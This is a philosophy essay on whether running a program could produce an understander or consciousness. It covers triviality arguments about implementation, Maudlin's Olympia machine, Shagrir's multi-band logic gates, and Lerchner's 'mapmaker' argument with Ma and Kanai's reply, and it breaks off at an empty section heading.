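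He is probably right, and his point matters for explaining minds if how a mind works depends on distinctions that the list leaves out. A machine could then have the right combinatorial-state automaton and still work in the wrong way. But this is a reason to require more than Chalmers does, and it does not support the view that rocks run programs.

Sprevak's second objection is that nobody has said what the mapping between physical and mathematical states really is. If the mapping turned out to depend on minds, implementation would too. He accepts that the same puzzle arises wherever people apply mathematics to the world. He is right that it is still a puzzle, but it gives no more reason to doubt that computation is objective than to doubt that temperature is objective.

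The third objection is much more serious if it works. Sprevak argues that triviality comes back even for combinatorial-state automata. Putnam's argument implies that each of several neighbouring regions of a wall implements any finite-state automaton we like. If we treat whatever happens at the borders between regions as the signals they exchange, the wall as a whole has separate parts, each in the right state at the right time, with something passing between them.

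So far, the argument matches only what the wall actually does. Sprevak says it is not hard to extend the argument to what the wall would have done, but he doesn't give the extension. It would have to show that if one region had been in a different state, its neighbours would have responded as the program's rules require, for every possible combination of states. The two clocks failed this requirement. Chalmers argued that a system can meet it blindly only by recording everything everywhere, which is why his imaginary system grew so fast. Until someone shows how a wall could meet it without that growth, the objection is unproved.

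Sprevak's criticism of the requirement of separate regions is stronger. Two radio signals at different frequencies can carry different information through the same space. The mercury delay line, an early form of computer memory, stored many items as pulses travelling through one tube of mercury. Parts of a real computer can therefore overlap in space, so "separate" has to mean something like "able to vary independently". Sprevak points out that it can't mean "treated as separate by us" if computation is to be objective. In 2012 he thought the answer would have to refer to what the parts represent. He has since tentatively suggested that no single account of implementation is right for every purpose.

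Schweizer thinks the search for extra conditions is a mistake. A wind-up clock can be described as a mechanism for telling the time, as metal that responds to air temperature, or as a doorstop. None of these descriptions is more basic than the others, and which one we use depends on what we want to explain. He says the same about computation. To explain how brains produce speech, scientists should use only mappings that follow the actual causes leading from what a person hears to what the person says. But he thinks Piccinini and others have wrongly turned this good practice for explaining brains into a definition of computing.

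This disagreement is partly about the word "computation". Schweizer agrees that some mappings follow the causes inside a system and others don't, and that the mappings for the rock and the pail don't. People's interests explain why scientists look for mappings that follow the causes, but not why a particular brain or machine has one. A defender of virtual minds can let Schweizer call both kinds of mapping "computation" and say that an understander requires one that follows the causes. Schweizer would still deny that any mapping is enough for a mind, since he thinks that having a mind is a matter of degree and involves many different abilities. No definition of implementation could answer this objection, because it is to the positive claim itself.

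Curtis-Trudel's view of the rival conditions is similar to Schweizer's. He thinks that causal accounts and accounts based on representation need not compete, because each labels systems in a way that suits certain explanations. An engineer comparing two chips may care only about their causal organisation, while a cognitive scientist may need to know what the states of a brain represent.

Curtis-Trudel also accepts that brains and computers might compute only by different standards. Suppose the best way to label brains groups their states partly by chemistry, while the best way to label computers groups their states by voltage. Then neither computes by the other's standard. This is harmless for science, and Curtis-Trudel thinks scientists can avoid confusion by saying which standard they are using. But it damages the virtual-mind reply, whose positive claim is that a machine could understand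 Chinese because it has the same organisation as something that does understand it. That claim requires a standard that applies to both brains and machines, which Chalmers's causal conditions provide.

### Which conditions bring back a user?

Searle's challenge was to explain how a machine could run a program without anybody's help. The conditions differ in how well they meet it:

| Condition | Is it a fact about the system? |
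|---|---|
| Reliable transitions, including ones that never happen | Yes |
| Separate parts for separate parts of the state | Yes, given a physical account of "separate" |
| Tokens that the system itself writes and reads | Yes |
| A mapping that is simple to apply | Yes, but someone has to decide how simple is simple enough |
| A function of computing | Perhaps for brains, but for machines it depends on the users |
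| Inputs and outputs of a certain physical kind | Yes, but someone has to say which kinds count |
| Labels that suit the context | No |

Sprevak observes that a brick wall can't be a word processor if a word processor has to take in keystrokes and produce written text. Schweizer's example is a drinks machine, which has to take real coins and give out real cans. He objects that coins aren't part of the mathematics of computation, so anyone who requires them has added part of an interpretation that suits people's purposes. He is right, and the point applies to conversation too. A person can understand Chinese through ink, sound or raised dots, so understanding doesn't require any particular kind of input.

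Egan (2012) argues that the strange mappings of Putnam and Searle don't make computational explanation trivial once we consider how a computation is used when someone exercises a mental ability. Use in this sense need not involve a user with purposes. One part of a brain can use the results of another without either part knowing what it is doing, just as later steps of the prime tester use the results of earlier ones.

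If a defender relies on causes and separate parts, the physical kind of the inputs hardly matters. Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata exclude the rock even without inputs, because the demands on their internal parts are so strict. The parts of the Chinese-speaking machine would still be disposed to respond to one another as the program requires, whether the machine was connected to a keyboard, a microphone or nothing.

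## Three hard cases for a definition of running a program

Chalmers's conditions exclude rocks and walls from running programs. They are harder to apply when a person carries out a program's rules, when most of a machine is idle, or when one circuit follows two sets of rules at once.

### Does the man in the room run the program?

Searle and most of his critics assumed that the man in the Chinese room runs the program. In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), the computer scientist Patrick Hayes held that the man only simulates running it, while the psychologist Stevan Harnad and Ned Block held that he really runs it.

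Hayes compared the man in the room to a programmer who debugs code by pretending to be the computer, writing down that x is now 17 and working out what comes next. The code doesn't cause the programmer to take these steps, and the man can likewise choose to stop following his instructions. In a computer, loading an instruction into the processor puts the circuits into a state that causes the next change, without anyone reading or obeying anything.

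Hayes concluded that no program is running in the room, so the man's ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant to what a running program might create. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Sprevak also objected in 2007 to the assumption that any system can run any program. Hayes's conclusion counters Searle's example, but it is an awkward way to defend a virtual understander, because if no program is running in the room, there is no virtual understander there either.

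Hayes proposed a test of whether the man is running the program. Someone asks him a question in Chinese and, while waiting for the answer, quickly asks him in English how it's going. If he complains that he is trying to keep track of all these rules, or agrees to forget them and go for a coffee, he isn't running the program. Hayes allowed that the man might memorise the rules so well that they worked in him like compiled code in a machine. But he thought the man would then go into a kind of coma while something else took over his voice, hearing and attention. This new speaker might ask in Chinese what those strange English noises were. Hayes wondered whether, if someone asked it in Chinese what was in its left trouser pocket, the man's hand would go down to find out without the man knowing why.

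Block replied that a man can become a mechanism that follows a set of rules by deciding to obey them, without being in a coma. If he says "Shut up" in English, the implementation is defective but still an implementation. Hayes asked when the defect was supposed to have begun, since snapping at the visitor might be a sensible way for the man to protect his memory of the Chinese, just as a busy computer might flash its screen when someone touches the keyboard. The comparison supports Block more than Hayes, because the computer is still running its program when it flashes its screen. The computer scientist Donald Perlis made the same point with the control-Z command, which suspends a program partway through. The program was still running before the interruption, and it is running again after it resumes.

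An answer in English would also be compatible with the virtual-mind reply. The man might complain in English about the rules while the conversation in Chinese continues politely, as we should expect if two subjects were present and only one of them knew English.

Hayes had a deeper reason for his view. He valued computers because they show how a purely physical machine can behave in ways that depend on what symbols mean. A chess-playing machine with a small person hidden inside does not show how a machine could play chess. Similarly, he thought, an account of the room that relies on a man who reads, understands and accepts goals assumes what it was meant to explain.

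This is a fair demand of a theory of the mind, but the room can meet it. Unlike the person hidden in the chess machine, who knew how to play chess, the man in the room doesn't know Chinese, and anything that matched shapes as reliably could take his place. Hayes himself allowed that an implementation may contain a little man if a lower-level mechanism can explain what he does.

Harnad thought that the definition of running a program shouldn't mention minds. In his view, a system runs a program if ordinary physical causes take it through the right symbolic states according to the right rules, and he saw no reason to exclude a person's decisions from those causes. He imagined an abacus with a single bead that moves only once, and asked what difference it could make whether a finger or a machine moved it. Hayes answered that the person uses mental abilities to move the bead and the machine doesn't.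 He also denied that rules cause a person to follow them. He gave the example of a man who reads a novel, thinks deeply about life and becomes a monk. The man's family would be unlikely to win a lawsuit claiming that the publisher caused his decision.

The lawsuit would fail because the monk is responsible for his own decision, but the novel may still have made a difference to it. If a willing clerk always carries out an instruction, the instruction makes a reliable difference to what happens next, which is all the counterfactual condition requires. Harnad's view also fits the usual idea of an effective procedure, a finite set of rules that someone can apply mechanically. Schweizer notes that a machine or a human must be able to follow such rules without knowing what the symbols mean. The philosopher Luke Kersten and a co-author make a related complaint about several recent arguments that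 ordinary computers can't be conscious because they don't implement programs in the right way. They think these arguments rest on confusing intuitions about implementation with intuitions about consciousness.

Hayes was right that the man's naps matter, but only because they make him unreliable. A conscientious man meets the counterfactual condition, unlike one who would walk out at the first long calculation. Harnad therefore has the stronger account of what it takes to run a program. He also believed that nobody in the room understands Chinese and that people who think otherwise are overinterpreting the symbols, but these beliefs don't follow from his definition.

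### Searle's human computer

In his 1990 address, Searle took much the same view of the operator as Harnad and Block. Turing had compared a mechanical computer with a human computer, a person who works through a calculation by following rules. Searle wrote that the human case has a program level "intrinsic to the system", because the person consciously follows the rules and this explains what they write down. He held that a mechanical computer only behaves as if it were following rules, and that its users supply the interpretation.

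The man in the room is a human computer in this sense, so the address that introduced the objection already contained the exemption Searle spelled out in 2014. On his account, the objection doesn't apply to a virtual understander in the room, but it does apply to one in an electronic computer running the same program.

Suppose the man works in the room at night, and an electronic computer takes over each morning, using the same rules and continuing from the same notes. The people outside notice no change. According to Searle, the program runs intrinsically at night but only relative to its users during the day. If a Chinese speaker existed only while the program ran intrinsically, that speaker would vanish every morning and return every evening with full memories of the day's conversation.

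Searle could accept this, because he thought nobody understands Chinese on either shift. But it makes observer-relativity a poor reason for treating the shifts differently. The man uses his awareness of the rules to get the right symbols onto the paper, and the computer does that without any awareness.

Searle could try to limit the exemption by borrowing an idea from his opponents. In the same address, he described their view of a computer that multiplies 6 by 8. At a lower level it only adds, below that it works on binary numbers, and at the bottom it prints and erases zeros and ones. As he understood this view, only the bottom level really exists and the higher levels are all "as-if". He replied that if the higher levels depend on an observer, the bottom one does too. That reply doesn't fit the room, where by his own account the man's rule-following is intrinsic. But he could still distinguish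 real from "as-if" levels, and say that the matching of shapes is real because the man is conscious of it, while the Chinese speaker belongs to an "as-if" level.

That would be a different objection, since it grants that the program is really running but denies that anything exists above it. Searle thought his opponents had already conceded this about multiplication, but they didn't have to. A clerk who follows the binary rules correctly gets 48 from 6 and 8, and would have got 54 from 6 and 9, even if the clerk has never heard of multiplication. That pattern is as real as the zeros and ones that produce it. Whether a higher-level pattern could amount to a person who understands Chinese is a further question, and calling the higher levels "as-if" doesn't answer it.

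### Olympia

Tim Maudlin agreed that there could be a second mind in the room. He imagined a man carrying out a program supposed to produce a toothache. Nobody would expect the man's own tooth to hurt, and any pain would be someone else's. But in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), Maudlin also argued that running a program is never enough for consciousness. His argument is a problem for the counterfactual condition, which defenders of virtual minds need to exclude the rock.

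He derives a contradiction from three claims. The first two belong to the computational theory of consciousness, and Maudlin thinks nearly everyone should accept the third:

1. Anything that runs a certain program on a certain input has a toothache while it does so.
2. Nothing has a toothache unless it is carrying out a computation that is more than trivial.
3. If two systems go through exactly the same physical activity over a period, they have the same experiences during that period.

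Maudlin begins with an ordinary machine called Klara that runs the toothache program. Klara could be made of anything, but he pictures clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each representing a bit by being full or empty. A part called the head moves to one trough at a time, checks whether it is full, and fills it, empties it or leaves it alone. The machine's next step depends on whether the head found the trough full or empty.

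He then picks one run of the program and rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them. If she visits a trough twice, a pipe joins it to a second trough further along, so the two always have the same contents. On this run, the head now moves only from left to right.

A much simpler machine, an arm that carries a hose along the row, can make the same changes to the water. Where Klara would empty a trough, the arm strikes a rod that opens the drain. The hose fills the troughs she would fill, and elsewhere a barrier diverts the water. But the arm would do the same things whatever was in the troughs, so it isn't running Klara's program. At most it computes a constant function, one that gives the same output for every input, so by the second claim it feels nothing.

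Maudlin adds a float to each trough to supply what is missing. A latch holds the float at the water level the trough should have when the arm arrives, and the arm releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at a different level, the float rises or falls and pulls a chain. Each step has its own spare copy of Klara, set to the state the program should have reached by that step and held still by a block in its gears. The chain removes the block, the copy takes over, and the arm stops.

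Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. If the troughs held any other pattern of water, Olympia would still do exactly what the program requires, because a copy of Klara would take over where the arm would have gone wrong. Olympia therefore meets the counterfactual condition. The first claim then implies that it has a toothache on the chosen run, even though only the arm operates and the copies of Klara stay still.

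Maudlin next imagines slipping a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each spare copy without letting it touch them. If a chain removed the original block, the gears would jam on the metal. Olympia therefore no longer runs the program, and the second claim implies that she no longer has a toothache. But on the chosen run no chain moves, and the metal touches nothing. Olympia goes through the same activity as before, so the third claim implies that her experience is the same. Maudlin also imagines the chains slowly rusting until they would snap if a float pulled them. Olympia's toothache would stop once the chains became too weak, although nothing else about the run had changed.

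Klein sums up the conflict in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*: consciousness depends on activity, while computation depends on structure. This puzzle is more troublesome than Putnam's rock. Klein notes in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin assumes suitable counterfactual restrictions have already ruled out the idea that everything runs every program.

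### Replies to Maudlin

A defender could say that two machines with different possible behaviour are physically doing different things. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine. Removing a few pins that the ball never comes near could change where it would go after a different push, but the ball still follows the same path for the same reasons.

One could also abandon the third claim and let idle parts affect experience. Maudlin applies this to the brain. Suppose scientists record every neuron in a person's brain during two periods and find the same pattern of firing. Between the two periods, a connection that played no part in the firing was cut. Anyone who abandons the third claim would have to take seriously the possibility that the person was conscious the first time and not the second, which is much harder to believe than the third claim.

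In *Conscious Computations*, the philosopher Valerie Hardcastle argues that Maudlin's reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that there could be no computational theory of multiplication. She describes a water machine that multiplies numbers but happens to receive only problems in which one number is zero, so all it does is empty tanks. The parts that would handle other problems never move, yet without them the machine wouldn't be running a multiplication program.

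She thinks Maudlin confused a particular computation with running a whole program. A particular computation depends only on what is happening at the time, whereas running a program also depends on what would happen with other inputs. In her view, a particular experience is like a particular computation. The simple arm therefore has the toothache, although it isn't a conscious system, because it wouldn't produce the right experiences in other circumstances. She says the same of leaves in her yard that the wind briefly arranges to match her brain state on waking.

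The parallel with multiplication is weak because it is puzzling that unused parts should determine whether something hurts, but not that they help determine which program a machine is running. Hardcastle avoids the puzzle by rejecting Maudlin's second claim and accepting that the bare arm feels pain. But the arm only replays one run of the program, much as Putnam's rock matches one. If that is enough for pain, the defender can no longer use the counterfactual condition to deny that rocks feel pain.

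Klein proposes a dispositional theory of implementation. On this theory, computing activity depends only on changes in the material that does the computing, and a system can run a program on some possible inputs without being able to run it on all. Jamming machinery that a run doesn't need would then limit what the system can do with other inputs without affecting the current run. The theory deals well with Klara, since any given run leaves some of Klara's gears unused.

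Olympia is like a woman who speaks Chinese but plays a recording of her own voice during a phone call, and will interrupt only if the caller says something unexpected. She can speak Chinese throughout the call, but the recording produces the answers. Similarly, the spare Klaras could run the program, but the arm produces the changes in the water. A defender can add the condition that the parts that would respond to different inputs must also produce the changes on the actual run. Klara meets this condition and Olympia doesn't, so Olympia has no toothache on the chosen run, whether or not there is metal between the gears.

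Maudlin would agree with much of this, since he concludes that active causal connections matter as well as counterfactual ones. But he would say that it gives up the computational theory, because Olympia satisfies the ordinary definition of running the program. A defender of the virtual-mind reply can accept that. In answering the earlier objections, the defender had already moved towards saying that an understander depends on a pattern of causes, and this condition specifies that those causes must be active.

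Chalmers's requirement of separate parts would not have solved the problem by itself. It excludes a version of Olympia in which a single arm stands in for many parts, but someone could still replace each part with its own recording and inactive substitute, which would spread the idle machinery throughout the system.

### Does the puzzle affect understanding?

Understanding a language is largely an ability, unlike a toothache, which is either present or absent at a given moment. A woman who knows Chinese still knows it when she is asleep, because she could reply in Chinese if someone woke her and spoke to her. An ability can depend on parts that are not being used. A bridge weakened by rust can no longer support a heavy lorry, even if no lorry ever crosses it. Similarly, jamming the spare Klaras could deprive Olympia of an ability to converse.

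Maudlin considered this way out but thought it was too easy, because people also exercise their understanding on particular occasions. An Olympia could be built to write a sentence in Chinese on its chosen run. It would write the sentence with understanding when its gears were free, but if metal were stuck between their teeth, it would write the same sentence in the same way without meaning anything by it. Maudlin found this as implausible as a toothache that depends on whether the metal is there.

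When the recording answers the caller, the woman isn't using her knowledge of Chinese to answer, though she may have used it to make the recording. Olympia's sentence likewise comes from the arm, so she isn't exercising understanding when she produces it, with or without the metal. The metal affects only whether she could have answered something else. A real conversation program has to use its information about restaurants to answer a question about them, so it could be exercising an ability when it answers.

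The puzzle is therefore less serious for understanding than for consciousness, if understanding can exist without consciousness. Searle denied that it could, and Maudlin thought there is a legitimate sense of "understanding" in which it can't. Anyone who claims that a program creates an understander in that sense also has to explain how it creates experience.

### One gate, two operations

Even when a machine is clearly running a program, it may not be clear which one. The gate with outputs of 4 and 7 volts computes "and" or "or" depending on which voltage counts as 1. This is a mild case. Swapping every 0 and 1 turns one reading into the other, so a defender can say that an understander depends on the pattern the two readings share.

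The philosopher Oron Shagrir describes a gate for which this answer isn't available. The gate in Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, has three bands of voltage. Low is below 2.5 volts, middle is from 2.5 to 5, and high is above 5. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case. An engineer who wants only two values can group the middle band with the low one or with the high one:

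| Inputs | Output | Middle counts as 0 | Middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and low | Low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| Low and middle | Middle | 0 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| Low and high | Middle | 0 and 1 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| Middle and middle | Middle | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| Middle and high | Middle | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| High and high | High | 1 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

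The gate computes "and" if the middle voltage band counts as 0, and "or" if it counts as 1. High is 1 and low is 0 on both readings, so the difference doesn't come from swapping the labels. The two readings group the voltages differently, and no rule for swapping 0s and 1s can translate one into the other. A wire that carries a 0 on the first reading could have a low or middle voltage, so it could carry either a 0 or a 1 on the second.

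Both readings also satisfy the counterfactual condition, because each gives the right result for every possible pair of inputs. Shagrir adds another gate that computes "and" on both groupings. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. If the two kinds of gate alternate in a chain, starting with this one, the chain computes "and, and, and, and" on one grouping and "and, or, and, or" on the other. Relabelling the 4-and-7-volt gates could not produce this difference, because it would turn every "and" in the chain into an "or".

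Shagrir suggests that engineers could build a large machine in this way that implements two complex automata at once, each of them sufficient for a mind if any program is. Three bands aren't enough for that, because a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 can't work on both groupings. An input of 3 volts counts as 0 on one grouping, so the output must be high, but it counts as 1 on the other, so the output must be low. One of Shagrir's own examples, a gate that is supposed to compute "exclusive or" on one grouping and "not both" on the other, runs into this problem. Two middle inputs give a middle output, so when the middle band counts as 1, two 1s give 1, but "not both" requires 0.

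A fourth band solves the problem, and Shagrir allows for devices with more bands. If the bands are numbered from the lowest, bands 3 and 4 count as 1 under one reading, and bands 2 and 4 count as 1 under the other. Each wire now carries two independent bits, and an engineer can build gates for any pair of operations. This is also much less mysterious, because it amounts to two computers sharing the same wires, as two radio signals can share the same space.

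### How many understanders?

Suppose one reading of such a machine gives the program for a conversation in Chinese and the other gives a different program of the same complexity. If a suitable program is enough for a mind, the machine could contain two minds. Shagrir thinks this counts against the idea that programs are enough. The extra mind would have no influence of its own on what the machine does and would have false beliefs about its situation. He also imagines two copies of the same mind in the same circuits, one seeing a red ball and the other a blue one.

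One way to avoid the extra mind is to say that only the most detailed automaton a system implements can have a mind. For Shagrir's first gate, that would be the automaton that distinguishes all three bands. Shagrir objects that, on this rule, a person would lose her mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. The rule seems arbitrary, since the neurons would still do everything they did before.

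Another way is to look at what the machine's outputs do. If a voltage above 5 makes a printer print and anything lower doesn't, only one reading of the final output fits the printed page. Shagrir replies that effects outside the machine can also be grouped in more than one way. A middle voltage might move an arm a little and a high one move it a lot, and "movement" could then include small movements or not. If we insist on a particular physical kind of output, he adds, a robot with metal arms could never run the same program as a person. And if connections to the outside determine which program has a mind, then the program alone isn't enough for a mind.

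He is right that none of this restores the claim that a program alone guarantees exactly one mind, but the virtual-mind reply never depended on that claim. Chalmers had already accepted that a computer running two suitable programs would have two minds, and Cole's Chinese and Korean speakers were meant to be two people with one operator. The reply does depend on there being a fact about which mind is answering the questions. There is such a fact, because one pattern of voltages determines which characters appear on the paper. If engineers disabled that pattern and left the other intact, the answers would stop making sense.

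The people outside can't find out through conversation how many other understanders there are. If the positive claim is true, the same circuits might contain someone who never gets to say anything. That makes the claim harder to believe, but it doesn't make the number of understanders depend on an observer. The engineer who chooses a grouping is only choosing which pattern to describe, and both patterns were already in the machine.

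## Does computation need a conscious interpreter?

Searle thought that a machine computes only if someone with a mind describes it as computing. If he was right, one might go further and argue that computation presupposes a conscious mind and so could never produce one. A defender who explains a virtual understander by the program that creates it would then have the explanation backwards.

### Who is the user?

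According to Searle, the owner of a store-bought computer interprets its states. In his 1990 address, he asked who could do this if the brain is a computer. His example was David Marr's theory of vision, in which the brain starts with a flat pattern of light on the retina and works out a description of a three-dimensional scene. "Who is reading the description?" Searle asked. A homunculus, or little person in the head, could read it, but the theory would then have to explain how the homunculus sees and understands. A second homunculus inside the first would need the same explanation. Searle thought that most computational theories of the mind made some version of this mistake.

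Dennett had proposed a way out in 1978. A theorist may start with a clever homunculus, he thought, as long as a team of stupider ones can replace it, still stupider ones can replace them, and the last ones are so simple that a machine could do their jobs. Searle explained the idea with the computer that multiplies 6 by 8:

1. The agent at the top knows how to multiply.
2. The agent below it can't multiply but can add, so it adds 6 to itself seven times.
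3. Agents below that can't add, but they can turn ordinary numerals into binary ones, so that 6 becomes 110.
4. Agents lower down know nothing about numbers and only apply rules to strings of 0s and 1s.
5. The agents at the bottom just write or erase a single digit.

In binary, adding 110 (6) to itself gives 1100 (12), and after seven additions of 110 the string is 110000 (48). Dennett concluded that no homunculus remains, because a switch can do the job of any agent at the lowest level and so none of these agents needs intelligence.

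Searle agreed that the agents get stupider but denied that the last one disappears. He thought the switch's two positions could be a 0 and a 1 only if a person outside the hierarchy treated them that way. Otherwise, he wrote, "we do not even have a syntax to operate with".

Dennett and Searle were addressing different problems, as Searle acknowledged in his summary. Dennett's method explains how a process can be clever although none of its parts is, and Searle's objection doesn't undermine that explanation. His objection is about labels, and it rests on his earlier claim that syntax is not in the physics. If an understander depends on a pattern of causes, the bottom agent only has to change in one way when the next switch is up and in another when it is down. It can do this without reading a 0, just as a mousetrap responds to a mouse without reading anything.

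Searle anticipated this answer. He said that without the homunculus we have only a pattern of events, and a pattern doesn't explain how a system works. The machine he was typing on simulated a typewriter, he noted, but that doesn't show that typewriters work by running word-processing programs. He also cited a famous study of the frog's eye, which explained how certain cells detect objects entirely in terms of the animal's anatomy and physiology, and nobody objected that it failed to identify a program.

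Neither example supports Searle as much as he thought. A word processor and a typewriter both produce a letter when someone presses a key, but few of the program's internal steps correspond to anything in the typewriter, so they are not a case of two systems with the same internal organisation. The passage he quoted about the frog describes a nerve fibre that ignores a general change in the light but keeps firing when a sharp edge enters its field and stays there, whatever the object's shape. A defender of virtual minds needs this kind of pattern in what a cell responds to and ignores.

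### Lerchner's mapmaker

Searle asked where an interpreter in the brain could be. In March 2026, Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argued that the interpreter has to come before any computation. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, calls this interpreter the "mapmaker". His argument runs as follows:

1. At the scale of brains and machines, physical processes are continuous.
2. Computation consists in manipulating symbols from a finite alphabet.
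3. Physical states become symbols only when an agent that already has experiences sorts them into a finite set and gives them meanings.
4. So nothing computes unless there is already a conscious agent.
5. Something that presupposes consciousness cannot produce it.
6. So a program can simulate experience but cannot instantiate it, that is, bring about a real case of it.

Lerchner thinks that physics gives rise to consciousness and that computation comes afterwards, whereas functionalists expect physics to give rise to computation, and computation to consciousness. In his account, a conscious creature meets many red things, filters out their differences and keeps what they have in common, which becomes its concept of red. Computation becomes possible once the creature attaches an arbitrary token to the concept, such as a word or a voltage, and makes rules for manipulating the tokens.

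He illustrates the arbitrariness with a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. One key for translating voltages into symbols produces a melody, such as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Other keys produce the same melody backwards, stock-market prices, or noise. Nothing about the voltages makes one key correct, so he concludes that the computation is not in the device.

The distinction between simulating and instantiating is easiest to see with photosynthesis. A graphics chip can model the process accurately without producing any glucose. But a program that simulates an adding machine gets real sums right, because all we want from an adding machine is the correct output for each input. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like glucose or more like addition, and the photosynthesis example doesn't settle this.

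The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Lerchner grants that a transistor can settle at 5 volts without anyone's help, which he calls discretization. He uses "alphabetization" for treating all the slightly different states near 5 volts as one symbol, and he thinks only a mapmaker can do this. He says a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the circuit but counts as no change in the mapmaker's scheme. In a well-made circuit, however, such a rise also makes almost no difference to the next gate. Engineers designed the circuit that way, but once they have built it, this is true whether or not anyone thinks of the two voltages as the same symbol.

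Lerchner's account of the mapmaker also makes premise 3 harder to defend. He says the mapmaker is the whole organism, not a homunculus, and that the organism doesn't choose how to divide things up, because its metabolism filters continuous surroundings into discrete states. This avoids a regress, but it means that a physical system can sort states into kinds through its own workings, with no prior act of interpretation. He then has to explain why metabolism can do this and a circuit can't. He would answer that only the organism has experiences, but the argument was supposed to show that the machine has none.

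Premise 5 is true only if the consciousness that comes first is the same as the consciousness to be explained. Conscious parents produce conscious children without any circularity. If conscious engineers must assign the symbols before a machine can compute, the computation presupposes the engineers' minds, and the virtual understander would be a different mind. The circularity is a problem for anyone who thinks every mind comes from computation, since no engineer came before the first brain, but not for someone who claims only that a machine people have built could understand Chinese. Lerchner could still say that the symbols exist only in the engineers' heads, so nothing in the machine could create an understander. This repeats Searle's argument that computation is observer-relative, and the order in which minds and computations arose doesn't strengthen it.

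Lerchner also argues that only the hardware causes anything. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts. He concludes that a conscious robot would owe its consciousness to what its chip is made of, whatever program the chip ran. But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. And the same neurons support experience when a person is awake but not when the person is under deep anaesthesia. Their activity differs between the two states, and a chip's activity changes with its program.

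### From consciousness to understanding

Lerchner's argument is about consciousness. To use it against a virtual understander, a critic must also assume that understanding a language requires consciousness. Searle accepted that assumption, but anyone who explains meaning by connections among states, or by links to the world, can reject it.

Lerchner nearly supplies the premise when he says that a program can group similar data but has no concept of red unless an experience of red anchors the group. This is plausible for red, but much less plausible for the concepts of a prime number, a mortgage or the word "unless", which don't correspond to any particular experience. A Chinese speaker needs many such concepts.

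Lerchner also concedes that a robot with sensors and limbs would solve the reference part of the problem, because its symbols would connect with things outside it. He denies only that this would give the robot experiences, or a felt sense of what the symbols mean. On the theories that Dretske, Fodor and Millikan developed, the right kind of connection is enough for a state to be about something. A critic who denies that the robot understands must therefore argue against those theories rather than just cite Lerchner's conclusion.

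### Interpretation and implementation

Shuqin Ma, a philosopher at Fudan University, and Ryota Kanai, of the Tokyo company Araya, answered Lerchner in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (June 2026). They accept that labels depend on observers, but argue that Lerchner and Searle wrongly treat the interpretation of a computation and its implementation as one thing. Calling a voltage "1" is interpretation. Whether that voltage opens a gate, stores a memory or alters what the circuit does later is part of the implementation, and relabeling the voltage would not change that.

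Critics of the objection accept that one series of voltages fits many descriptions, but they answer the Beethoven example with the counterfactual condition. Suppose one device plays a stored tune, while another calculates each price from the previous price and incoming orders. On one occasion, both happen to go through the same voltages. If someone raises a voltage early in the run, the tune continues as before, but all the later prices change. The two devices are therefore organised differently, whatever labels we give their voltages.

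The interventions show only which states depend on which. Nothing in the second device makes its voltages represent prices rather than, say, water levels that obey the same rule. A defender of virtual minds still needs a theory of meaning to explain what an understander's states are about. But the interventions do show that the organisation is in the machine, which Lerchner denied.

Ma and Kanai propose two criteria for any computational property that might matter to consciousness. They call them C1 and C2.

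A property passes C1 if it stays the same when someone renames the system's variables without changing how the system behaves. A triangle's angles pass because they stay the same when someone swaps the x-axis and the y-axis. A coin's winning side in a bet fails because it depends on what the players agreed.

C2 tests a system by intervention. First, the system's variables must constrain one another, so that changing one alters the future of the others. Second, the system must respond to such changes in a characteristic way. A bimetallic strip, which bends when heated, responds reliably to interventions, but it fails the first requirement because it has only one variable at the simple level where people usually explain it. A recording of a complicated process fails the second because, if someone alters an intermediate state, the playback doesn't react as the original process would have.

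Ma and Kanai intend both tests as minimum requirements for consciousness, and they leave the remaining requirements to theories of consciousness.

### Three tiers of choice

Lerchner might reply that an observer still has to decide what the variables are. He argues that anyone who identifies a state as a "readout" or a "hidden state" has already done a mapmaker's work. Ma and Kanai answer by separating three tiers of choice that people make when they describe a system as computing:

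| What someone chooses | Example | Can the choice be wrong about the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Calling a voltage a note or a price | No, because it only renames things |
| The system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to consider | Studying one group of neurons or a whole brain area; measuring firing rates or membrane voltages | Yes, if the effects it predicts don't occur |
| The grain, or level of detail | Treating several similar states separately or as one | Yes, given the choices above and a criterion for the best grain |

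They concede that the choice of labels is arbitrary, and that people, not the system, make the choices in the middle row. But a scientist who divides up a brain badly will predict effects that experiments fail to find, whereas no experiment could show that a voltage was really a C sharp.

For the grain, they think that the system's own behaviour can decide. One of the criteria they mention is effective information, a measure associated with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. A small example shows how it works. Imagine a system with four states. From any of the first three it moves at random to one of those three, and from the fourth it always returns to the fourth. Someone puts the system into each state equally often and looks at what it does next. Effective information measures how much the next state reveals about the state the person chose:

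- With four separate states, the next state has 2 bits of variety, of which ¾ × log<sub>2</sub>3, or about 1.19 bits, is random noise. That leaves about 0.81 bits.
- With the first three states grouped as one, and the person choosing equally often between the group and the fourth state, each is always followed by itself. The next state has 1 bit of variety and no noise, which leaves 1 bit.

By this measure the coarser description is better, and anyone who does the calculation will get the same result. But the result depends on starting with those four states and trying them equally often. Ma and Kanai accept that limit, saying that the best grain is independent of observers only once someone has chosen the boundary, variables and interventions in a way that stands up to evidence.

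A different criterion might favour a different grain. According to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, the relevant grain is the one at which the parts' effects on one another form the most integrated whole. It is therefore uncertain which organisation matters for a mind, but this uncertainty doesn't imply that the answer depends on an observer's interpretation. Doctors can likewise disagree about which ingredient of a medicine cures a disease, even though their opinions don't determine which one does.

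### A network, a table and a chatbot

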